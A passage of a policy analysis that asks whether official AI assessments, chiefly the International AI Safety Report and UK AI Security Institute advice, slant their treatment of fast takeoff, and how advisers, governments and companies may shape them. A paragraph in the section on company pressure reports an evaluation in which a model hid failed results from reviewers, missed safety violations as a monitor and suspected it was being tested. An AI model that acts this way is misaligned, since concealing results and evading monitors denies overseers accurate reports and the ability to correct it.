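The passages on fast progress have become more explicit in later editions, whereas they should have become vaguer if reviewers were gradually weakening them. The interim version of May 2024 has one short paragraph on the subject, in which AI "might be deployed" to speed up AI research. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described this as something developers were increasingly doing, and included a separate subsection and a chart of test results. The 2026 edition added forecasts and the possibility of decades of progress in years.

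| Edition | How fast AI might advance | What AI might do to AI research | Probabilities given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly | Might speed it up, with an effect that is becoming harder to predict | None |
| First, January 2025 | The same three speeds, each with support from experts and evidence | Increasingly speeds it up, with an effect that few have studied | None |
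| Second, February 2026 | Anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration | Could bring decades of progress in years | 20% and 8% for six years' progress in two |

The idea has also become more prominent. The interim report's executive summary does not mention that AI could speed up its own development, whereas the 2026 summary uses that possibility to explain how progress might "accelerate dramatically". Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and dropped topics such as copyright and environmental damage, which leaves relatively more room to discuss fast progress.

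These changes count against a steady softening from one edition to the next. But the wording may still have lagged behind the evidence, because AI was doing far more AI research in early 2026 than in May 2024. Writers who always stated what they had believed a year earlier would also have produced stronger text each time.

The January 2025 edition offers a small comparison between one author and many. Its chapters, which had 96 contributors, allow for slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. Bengio, the chair, wrote a first-person note on OpenAI's o3 model that mentions continued fast progress and acceleration but not a slowdown. He also admitted that until recently he thought AI could not do so well on one of the tests. The note is blunter than the chapters, as one would expect if joint drafting softens strong claims. But Bengio was responding to results that the chapter writers had not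 seen, which could explain the whole difference.

### Recorded objections

The 2024 rules let any member of the nominated panel put a differing view into the report, as a footnote or in an appendix. One member, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe, did so in the interim report. Seoighe wrote that the general tone was "excessively negative" and might make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and also asked for more on social effects and human rights. Seoighe did not mention the speed of AI progress in either objection, but the complaint about tone is the opposite of the charge that official texts are too mild.

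The next edition, Bengio (2025), was more reassuring in places. It added a statement that AI usually helps the people and organisations that use it, and a warning that uncertainty about the future can lead to fatalism. These additions may be a response to Seoighe, although the interim report had already stressed that nothing about AI's future was inevitable. If they are, one nominee's objection changed the report's tone, but the report still treated extremely rapid progress as possible.

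The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views, though nominees seem to have kept the option of recording dissent. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed the agreed procedures, and its *International AI Safety Report* notice (2024), which officials updated in July 2025 during work on the second edition, still says that members can have their dissent noted. The nominees' silence is hard to interpret. They may have agreed with the text, won their changes earlier in private, or decided that a public objection was not worth the trouble. A nominee who thought the report too mild would also have had to say so in public, with their name listed next to their country's.

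None of the three editions shows what the writers or reviewers cut. The writers could have drafted a sentence giving a fast takeoff a 30% chance and removed it after one round of comments, and readers of the published text would not know. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, which is how outsiders learned that reviewers had questioned the glacier date. The 2024 rules for the AI report call for an open process but do not require the secretariat to publish drafts or comments. If the secretariat published them, outsiders could check whether reviewers had asked for weaker wording on takeoff and how often the writers agreed.

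## The charge that advisers from the safety community tilt the reports

Critics who find official texts too mild often blame the reviewers. Other critics charge that so many people from the safety community advise, staff and write for public bodies that speculative dangers, including fast takeoff, get more attention than the evidence justifies.

### From a grant to an official report

The alleged influence starts with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do as much good as they can. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Some members came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe would do more good than almost anything else. The movement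 overlaps heavily with the safety community, but many people work on AI risk without belonging to it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to the movement, pays for much of this work. It is now called Coefficient Giving (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds think tanks, research groups and fellowships, and some of the people in them later advise or join governments.

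Jason Matheny's career followed most of the route that Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes. He was the founding director of CSET, which opened in 2019 with the help of a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. He then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and went on to run RAND, a think tank that Washington relies on for technical advice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

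None of this is illegal or unusual. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do the same. The critics worry that an official who looks for AI expertise in several places may keep finding people with the same funder.

### Capture without bribes

The legal scholar James Kwak calls this kind of influence "cultural capture." In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he describes it as reaching the same outcomes as traditional capture without corruption. The theory grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak argued that banks had won over their regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation was in the public interest.

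According to ProMarket, Kwak proposed that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if they see its advocates as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. All three mechanisms could apply to AI. A young civil servant with a computer science degree may identify more with safety researchers than with trade unionists, and may defer to a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The influence can also come from outside industry. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats scientific expertise as a possible channel of capture, since capture can be intellectual or ideological as well as commercial.

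Cultural capture is hard to prove. Officials also hold views of their own, and Kwak found it difficult to tell cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that any regulatory decision has many possible causes and that data on social ties are scarce.

Good evidence for the charge would show that officials changed their minds after contact with the safety community, by more than new evidence could explain, and that similar officials without such contact did not. Suppose forty congressional offices asked for an AI fellow and a lottery gave fellows to twenty of them. If those twenty later took fast takeoff more seriously than the other twenty, the fellows would be the likely cause. Without a lottery, the difference might arise because offices already worried about AI are more inclined to take a fellow who shares the worry. Even a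 clear effect would not show that the officials had been misled, because the fellows might have taught them something true.

### Washington's fellows

Politico published the best-documented accusation in October 2023. It concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first cohort. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted licences for advanced AI and whose fellow came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

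The network also pushed for particular policies. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, saying that about 40 congressional staff had already received it. Alstott asked recipients to keep the plan off the public internet because, a RAND spokesperson said, it was unfinished. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz. They also feared that Congress would neglect present harms such as bias and misinformation.

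Those accused denied steering anyone. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said many of its grantees in AI policy did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. CSET and RAND both said donors had no say in their findings. But Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document is clearer evidence of a preference about subject matter than of a test of belief.

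Politico's reporting leaves little doubt about the money and the access, but it contains no example of an official changing an estimate of takeoff speed. The critics it quotes objected to licensing and to the attention given to extinction. Someone can fear extinction from AI and still expect a takeoff that lasts decades. CSET got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2023, yet its 2026 paper on research automation gives as much room to a plateau as to an explosion. One would not expect that if the donor had paid for a particular view.

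In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader complaint, about what they call narrative influence, on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms. They argue that if policymakers come to treat superhuman AI as inevitable, they will ask how to control it and not whether anyone should build it. They add that probabilities of such an event are personal judgements that only look like measurements, and that focusing on distant catastrophes suits companies whose current products do harm.

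Their concrete example is Max Katz, a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of the leaders of the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. The placement does show that a channel existed, but not what influence Katz had. Heinrich had already helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so Katz cannot explain his interest in the subject. Their point about false precision is stronger, and it applies to any official text that quotes a probability of takeoff without attribution.

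### Britain's taskforce and the later charges

A British inquiry from the same year is more relevant to official assessments. The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, looked into the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute also helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The Citizens named four people. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director. David Krueger, an academic who later co-wrote the interview study by Field and colleagues, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. The complaint about Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the 2023 summit, was that the founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's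 company. The main complaint about Yoshua Bengio was that Google had given $10 million to Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Krueger had also helped Mila get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

The department responsible for the taskforce did not answer the reporters' questions, according to *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a version of the findings published by Byline Times. The taskforce's progress report had said that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. That is a weak reply, and The Citizens fairly asked why the taskforce had not also chosen experts with a different outlook.

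Still, we cannot tell from these ties what the four believed about takeoff, and Christiano is an awkward example for the critics. In a well-known 2018 blog post, Christiano argued against an abrupt takeoff, predicting that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Such growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the prediction put Christiano on the gradual side of a long argument within the safety community. An official advised by Christiano might have become less worried about a takeoff lasting months. The institute's November 2026 primer does not argue for a fast takeoff either.

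American politicians have made the same charge because they want less regulation, whereas The Citizens and AlgorithmWatch want more attention to present harms. In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, was acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reproduces part of his letter, in which he wrote that the centre seemed to have helped shape a document on the misuse of advanced models from NIST, the US standards agency. His evidence was that the document "cites the Centre multiple times". The centre told reporters that it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

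Cruz at least named an official text, but government writers may cite a group often either because it has captured them or because few others have published on the topic. He also accused the centre of focusing on unemployment and inequality, the sort of everyday harm that Politico's critics said this network ignored.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, widened the charge in November 2025, alleging that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent more than $1 billion. As evidence that the spending had worked, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. In Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson replies that leaders across the political spectrum see unprecedented risks in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism,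 adds that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' concerns. A poll Forlini cited in September 2026 somewhat weakens Adelstein's reply, since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But company leaders' warnings and that summer's incidents could explain much of this result, and opinion polls are not evidence of how experts draft a report.

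The attacks intensified in the same month, when the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reports. Neither remark cites a sentence in an official assessment that the movement allegedly distorted.

### Who wrote the 2026 safety report

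The *International AI Safety Report* is a better place to test the charge because it lists its contributors. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, names 33 writers under the chair and 24 senior advisers, with an affiliation for each. The table sorts them by that affiliation alone, counting a person as part of the safety community if their listed organisation's main concern is severe risk from advanced AI. It leaves out grants, friendships and private beliefs because outsiders cannot check them consistently. Even well-known people are hard to label. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an early figure in effective altruism who now denies any link to it.

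| Affiliation in the report | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned with severe AI risk | 7: Davidson and Hadshar (Forethought), Fox (KIRA Center), Manning (Centre for the Governance of AI), Murray (SaferAI), Ng (Concordia AI), Stix (Apollo Research) | 0 |
| Doubtful | 3: Douglas (Telic Research), Ho (Epoch AI), Moulange (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | 0 |
| University or academic research institute | 18 | 20 |
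| Other organisation | 3 | 4 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **24** |

The safety community supplied between 7 and 10 of the 33 writers, or 21% to 30%, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. Epoch AI studies AI progress in general and has published results that count against a fast takeoff. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on biological risks. Raymond Douglas has written about humanity gradually losing influence to AI, but Telic Research's mission is less clear.

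The rule probably undercounts the safety community. Stephen Casper and David Duvenaud work on AI safety but appear under their universities, and adding them to the ten would bring the share to 36%. The table also counts two senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as academics, though they are among the best-known scientists to warn that AI could end in catastrophe. Bengio lists LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, beside his university. Sorting people by their public statements would put more of them in the safety community than this table does, but it would require many more arguable decisions.

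By any of these counts, the safety community is heavily overrepresented compared with AI research as a whole, where only a small minority works on severe risks. This is partly because the reports cover risks at the frontier of AI, and an editor choosing writers would naturally look for people who study those risks.

On takeoff, the critics can point to specific names. Two of the report's writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, work at Forethought, the small organisation that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. A third, Anson Ho, estimated the returns to AI research that Chan and colleagues used in their calculation. But a team picked to promote fast takeoff would hardly have included Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu. Kapoor, who was in the same writing group as the other three, wrote *AI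 as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report. Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist who was also a senior adviser, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

### Why a list of names cannot settle it

The list of contributors shows who could have influenced the text, but Bengio and colleagues do not say who drafted which passage. Davidson may have written the lines about research automation, commented on them, or worked only on another chapter. Sam Manning counts towards the seven, but he studies AI's effects on jobs, which the report covers in a separate section. A senior adviser reads a consolidated draft and may have less effect on a sentence than the junior writer who wrote it.

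Bengio's concern about AI may also have led him to recruit takeoff researchers, rather than resulting from their influence. Under the drafting rules the chair chooses the writers, and Bengio was publicly worried about AI's dangers before this team existed. If he recruited them for that reason, replacing them might have changed little, since he would still have had the last word on the text. The tilt would then be an example of what Kwak called plain old ideology, not capture, on the part of whoever appointed the chair.

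The text is better evidence of a tilt than the advisers' names. If the safety community had tilted it, the takeoff passage should lean further towards fast progress than AI researchers in general do, and it does not seem to. Bengio and colleagues list a stall as well as an acceleration. They also write that there is "minimal empirical understanding" of how AI might speed up its own development, and warn that large experiments may take too long for progress to accelerate much.

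AI researchers in general are no more dismissive of rapid progress than the safety report is. The 2023 survey that gave 2047 as the median date for human-level AI also asked them about an argument that, once AI did nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About half of those who answered thought there was at least an even chance that the argument was broadly right. The safety report makes much the same argument in its sentence about decades of progress in years, but gives it no probability.

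This comparison can rule out only a large tilt. People who find the subject interesting are more likely to answer surveys about it. A passage can also match the field's average opinion and still be there because of a few enthusiasts, when a different team might have used the space for something else.

Kapoor, who would have had good reason to object to a tilt, has publicly praised the report. In early 2025 he told his university that the first edition was an important evidence-based overview (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). He said its value lay in showing what experts with "wildly different opinions" could agree on, and that it was also useful to set out where they disagreed. In the same conversation he complained that the wider debate had shifted from evidence towards "speculation and existential risks", so he evidently did not see the report as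 part of that shift.

Kapoor's praise is limited evidence because he led the first edition's section on openly available models, and contributors tend to speak well of their own work. In that section he argued for looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already find elsewhere. He gave the example of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that got information about biological weapons from a language model, all of which was also on Wikipedia. He also did not comment on takeoff, which the second edition covers more than the one he praised. But he joined the writing group for the second edition, which he probably would not have done if he thought the safety community had taken over the first.

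### A question few outsiders study

The points above do not answer a subtler form of the charge. Official writers can summarise the literature on takeoff fairly and still produce a slanted report if the literature itself is slanted. Much of it comes from a small circle that includes Davidson, Ho and Krueger.

Outsiders have had little reason to study takeoff. Companies keep their data secret, academia attaches a stigma to the subject, and journals have no established field for the work. A computer scientist who thinks the idea is silly will usually ignore it, because refuting it would take a year and earn little credit. Open Philanthropy and similar funders will pay for research on the question, so the people who study it tend to be those who already thought it mattered.

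A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. In a field of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 think a fast takeoff is likely and 900 do not. If one in ten of the believers writes a paper on it, but only one in 300 of the sceptics does, there will be ten papers in favour and three against. A scrupulous reviewer would report that 77% of the papers support the view that a fast takeoff is likely, though only 10% of the researchers hold it. This gap would arise without bribery or distorted findings, and adding reviewers would not correct it, because they would read the same 13 papers.

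The number of advisers from the safety community could also reflect people becoming convinced by the argument after looking at it closely. Headcounts alone cannot show whether this or bias is the explanation. The specialists' published work gives some reason to trust them, because it does not always favour their supposed side. Ho's estimates, for example, allow for a feedback loop that dies out.

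Official reports can also understate a question's importance when few people study it, because a synthesis of published work then has little to cite and covers the question briefly. A minister may conclude from the two paragraphs on research automation that experts consider it unimportant, when hardly anyone has had the money, data and inclination to work on it.

Governments could find out which way the bias runs by paying economists and computer scientists with no ties to the safety community or the AI companies to estimate r from the same data that Ho used. If they also got central values above 1, which would mean that progress keeps accelerating, the charge that Ho's figures reflect a like-minded circle would be much weaker. If they consistently got values below 1, critics would have better evidence of a tilt than any list of grants and job titles has given them.

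## Pressure from governments and AI companies on official findings

Governments commission assessments, companies build the systems the assessments describe, and both have interests in how a report treats takeoff. Governments can act on those interests by setting a report's scope and budget, and through ministers' choices about what to endorse or publish. Companies can do so by deciding who may test their models, and both can comment on drafts. These opportunities for influence are easy to document, but proving that they changed a sentence about takeoff is much harder because it takes an earlier draft, a reviewer's comment or a witness.

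### Scope, names and money

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Crown owns the copyright. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the secretariat inside the AI Security Institute provides operational support. Bengio and colleagues list 14 secretariat staff, nine at the institute and five at Mila in Montreal.

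A sponsor has the most influence at the start, when it decides what the scientists should study. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope, which left more room for takeoff. Bengio writes that this scope followed "extensive consultation" and was partly meant to complement the UN panel's work. A government that wanted less coverage of takeoff could have asked for a report on bias and copyright instead.

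The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

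A security mandate could lead officials to neglect takeoff, since it prioritises threats from attackers. In Britain it did not do so for long. By November 2026, the institute's staff had written a primer on recursive self-improvement and a letter to the prime minister about it.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to place three of the American centre's senior officials under the White House's directors of science policy and cybersecurity. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre helps to test new models before release, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Such secrecy could hide from the public either signs that research is accelerating or how thin the evidence for an acceleration is.

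Government spending also creates conflicting incentives. The latest British Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. An institute whose budget grows when ministers are alarmed has a reason to stress fast progress. But the Treasury has also planned for AI to produce growth. *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, reports that the 2025 Spending Review gave £2 billion to the government's AI plan, and that Kyle called AI "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Ministers counting on those savings would prefer AI that becomes useful soon and stays manageable, which is also the outlook that suits company investors best.

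### A new name by presidential order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes the order's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This is the clearest case of a government changing official language about AI. The Commerce Department's centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Less than two weeks later, on 12 October, the British AI Security Institute used the centre's new name in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

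Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is where a takeoff would end. An American official who follows the order uses that word for today's chatbots. Taken literally, the label greatly overstates how far AI has come, but it contains no forecast, and most readers will probably treat it as branding. The greater problem may be that an official who wants to warn that superintelligence could arrive in 2029 no longer has a separate word for it.

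The order has limits. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a State Department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The change in wording is also visible to the public, unlike a change made to a draft.

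### The report that Washington did not back

Bengio's January 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed China, but not the United States, among the countries that had nominated advisers. Bengio confirmed that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 report and then declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's question about the decision, and the administration gave no public reason.

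The officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been following a general policy. The United States had objected to how the UN chose its AI panel, and it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the month before publication. A general policy seems more likely, because the administration acted the same way on issues that didn't involve AI forecasts.

A government can change a report by threatening not to sign it, but only while the report is still a draft. Bengio thinks a wider consensus is better, so he had a reason to accommodate a government that might withdraw. Yet the passages on acceleration were more explicit in 2026 than in 2025. If the Americans asked for milder ones, they had little visible success, though the drafts may have been stronger than the published text. American officials who stay outside the process will have less say over future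 editions and will find it easier to ignore them.

### What companies can comment on and what they can withhold

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not listed as a reviewer. About thirty civil society organisations also reviewed it, though one, NASSCOM, is a trade association for Indian technology companies. None of the writers or senior advisers lists a post at a leading AI developer, so a company that wanted a change had to persuade someone outside the industry to make it.

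The companies would not all have wanted the same change. A firm raising money on the promise of automated researchers might welcome a strong passage on research automation, while a firm fighting licensing rules might want a weak one. All of them have an interest in keeping technical secrets out of print and avoiding sentences that a regulator could quote against them. Other reviewers could push back. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented informally, and he is unlikely to have asked for less about takeoff. Since the reviewers' comments are not public, the list shows only that the reviewers had access.

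Companies have more control over the evidence itself. *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give American officials early access to new models for national security tests. Britain also relies on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to build best practice with them. Companies that give access voluntarily can withdraw it, so testers may hesitate to publish unwelcome results.

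Despite depending on access, the British institute has published findings that embarrass OpenAI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers in the institute's evaluation. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. However, these findings concern how far people can trust the model, and a company might react differently to an estimate of how fast its research was speeding up.

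The only documented case of a company changing a text on takeoff is Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment. METR is a nonprofit, so its assessment was not official. The redactions removed support for METR's estimate but did not change the estimate.

### Whether ministers now go further than their scientists

Andy Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026 shows how an insider's view can reach a prime minister without passing through a scientific report. On Saturday 28 November, he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace worried them. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), from the institute's directors, is dated the next day and appeared on the institute's website. On Monday Burnham addressed a committee of MPs, and his office published the letter that afternoon.

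The qualifications became weaker on the way from the scientists to the prime minister's prepared statement.

| Date | Source | Claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Progress could "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI speeds up AI research | "plausible", alongside a slowdown or plateau |
| 29 November | De Zoete and Burnikell, as Faisal quotes them | Capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | "highly uncertain" |
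| 30 November | Prime Minister's Office, on Burnham's remarks | AI development may soon involve "little or no human at all" | "looks like we could be approaching" |
| 30 November | Burnham's prepared statement | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | None |

Burnham expressed more certainty than either scientific text, but he gave no date for the tipping point and no estimate of how fast AI would improve after it. Part of the difference between his view and the February report comes from the nine months of new evidence in between. The letter is the fairer comparison, and it was already grave, since De Zoete and Burnikell saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

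The Prime Minister's Office writes that AI is advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is an exaggeration, given that Amodei suggested in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Prime Minister Burnham had practical reasons to speak strongly. He was announcing a Cabinet committee, preparing to lead the G20 group of large economies, and asking other governments to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Telling them that the experts were highly uncertain would have made it harder to argue for urgency.

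The company heads may have influenced the speech, but it is hard to say how. Burnham's words are closer to Amodei's January forecast than to the doubts Hassabis expressed that month about AI improving itself without people. Burnham may have found Amodei more convincing, Hassabis may have changed his mind, or the institute's letter may have been enough by itself.

The letter certainly used company data. As evidence that AI already builds AI, it cited Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research in August, and OpenAI's valuation of its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Faisal notes that nobody had independently audited either number. Companies thus had a traceable influence on an official text about takeoff, in the direction of more alarm. But quoting a company's figures is not the same as yielding to pressure, and leaving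 out the only available data would have made the letter worse.

Ministers' control over which advice is published creates a further bias. Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter that supported his speech. A minister whose advisers had written that progress was slowing could have kept their letter private. Outsiders who see only published advice may therefore think that officials agree with ministers more often than they do. Ministers have less of this power over the *International AI Safety Report*, because Bengio's team decides what goes into it and people expect an edition each year.

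Other ministers have been milder than the scientists. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity in his foreword to the February report and did not mention AI speeding up its own development. In the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers conference*, the speaker acknowledges fears of a future in which AI takes the intellectual lead, then says he believes "just the opposite". He was speaking about better public services at an AI company's event. Ministers seem to choose the tone that serves the policy they are announcing, so one speech is a poor guide to a government's view of takeoff.

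### Meetings and jobs in Westminster

Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. The investigation describes easy access for companies, but their message changed over time. In 2023 Hassabis briefed Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. In November 2024 he told Keir Starmer's cabinet how AI could help the state work better. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had just discovered how hard governing was. Both briefings may have been accurate, but they addressed different questions, and the second gave ministers little reason to think about takeoff.

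Henry de Zoete, who co-signed the letter to Burnham, had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley before he joined Downing Street in 2022. He arranged for OpenAI and Anthropic executives to repeat to the British government a warning they had given the White House, that they did not fully understand their own models. A critic could call him a friend of the industry who brought its message into government, but his institute has since published damaging results about OpenAI's best model. Dunn also heard that professors and vice-chancellors filled the official advisory system and that few of its members worked at technology companies. One would expect the reverse if the industry had taken it over.

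Sunak's later work for an AI company raises a different worry. As prime minister he hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and in 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, found in *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that Sunak had met Anthropic once as prime minister, at a round table with other companies, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. It also found that Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as opposition leader, and that he promised to give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

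The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It was still concerned that he might seem to offer Anthropic unfair access, so it barred him from lobbying the government and limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. These conditions expired in July 2026, two years after he left office.

The appointment came too late to explain the first two versions of the safety report. But ministers now in office might hope for similar jobs and avoid offending future employers. Anthropic warns publicly about recursive self-improvement, so a minister who wanted to please it might emphasize takeoff more, while a company fighting regulation might prefer that ministers say nothing about it.

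According to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, Kyle asked a Google executive to "sense check" AI policy while he was technology secretary. This comes closer to influence over a text than an ordinary meeting does, because he invited a company to comment on the substance. However, the request concerned policy rather than official findings, and it does not show what Google said or whether Kyle changed anything. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* catalogues many attempts at corporate capture, including political donations, but likewise acknowledges that the researchers could not draw a causal link from them.

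### Two opposite accusations

Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in an October 2025 essay that AI was not yet improving itself, but was already improving parts of its successors with growing independence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would hurt startups. On this theory, a company talks up takeoff so that governments will write rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

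Amodei answered a week later. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, which were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian transparency law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply to the claim about small rivals, but warnings may still benefit Anthropic commercially by helping it present itself as the careful supplier.

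Later events fit the theory poorly. After Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that Dunn says normally goes to Chinese firms. Because the dispute was about military use and surveillance, it is weak evidence about the company's motives for discussing takeoff, but a firm that had captured Washington would presumably have fared better. Sacks also did not identify an official assessment that Anthropic had altered.

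The opposite accusation is that companies play down the danger to avoid rules. Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, reportedly objected to the British government's focus on safety around the time of the 2023 summit. "You're putting people off AI," a former official recalled him saying. This account comes from one anonymous source, and the complaint was about safety in general rather than takeoff. It apparently failed, because Sunak went ahead with the summit and the institute.

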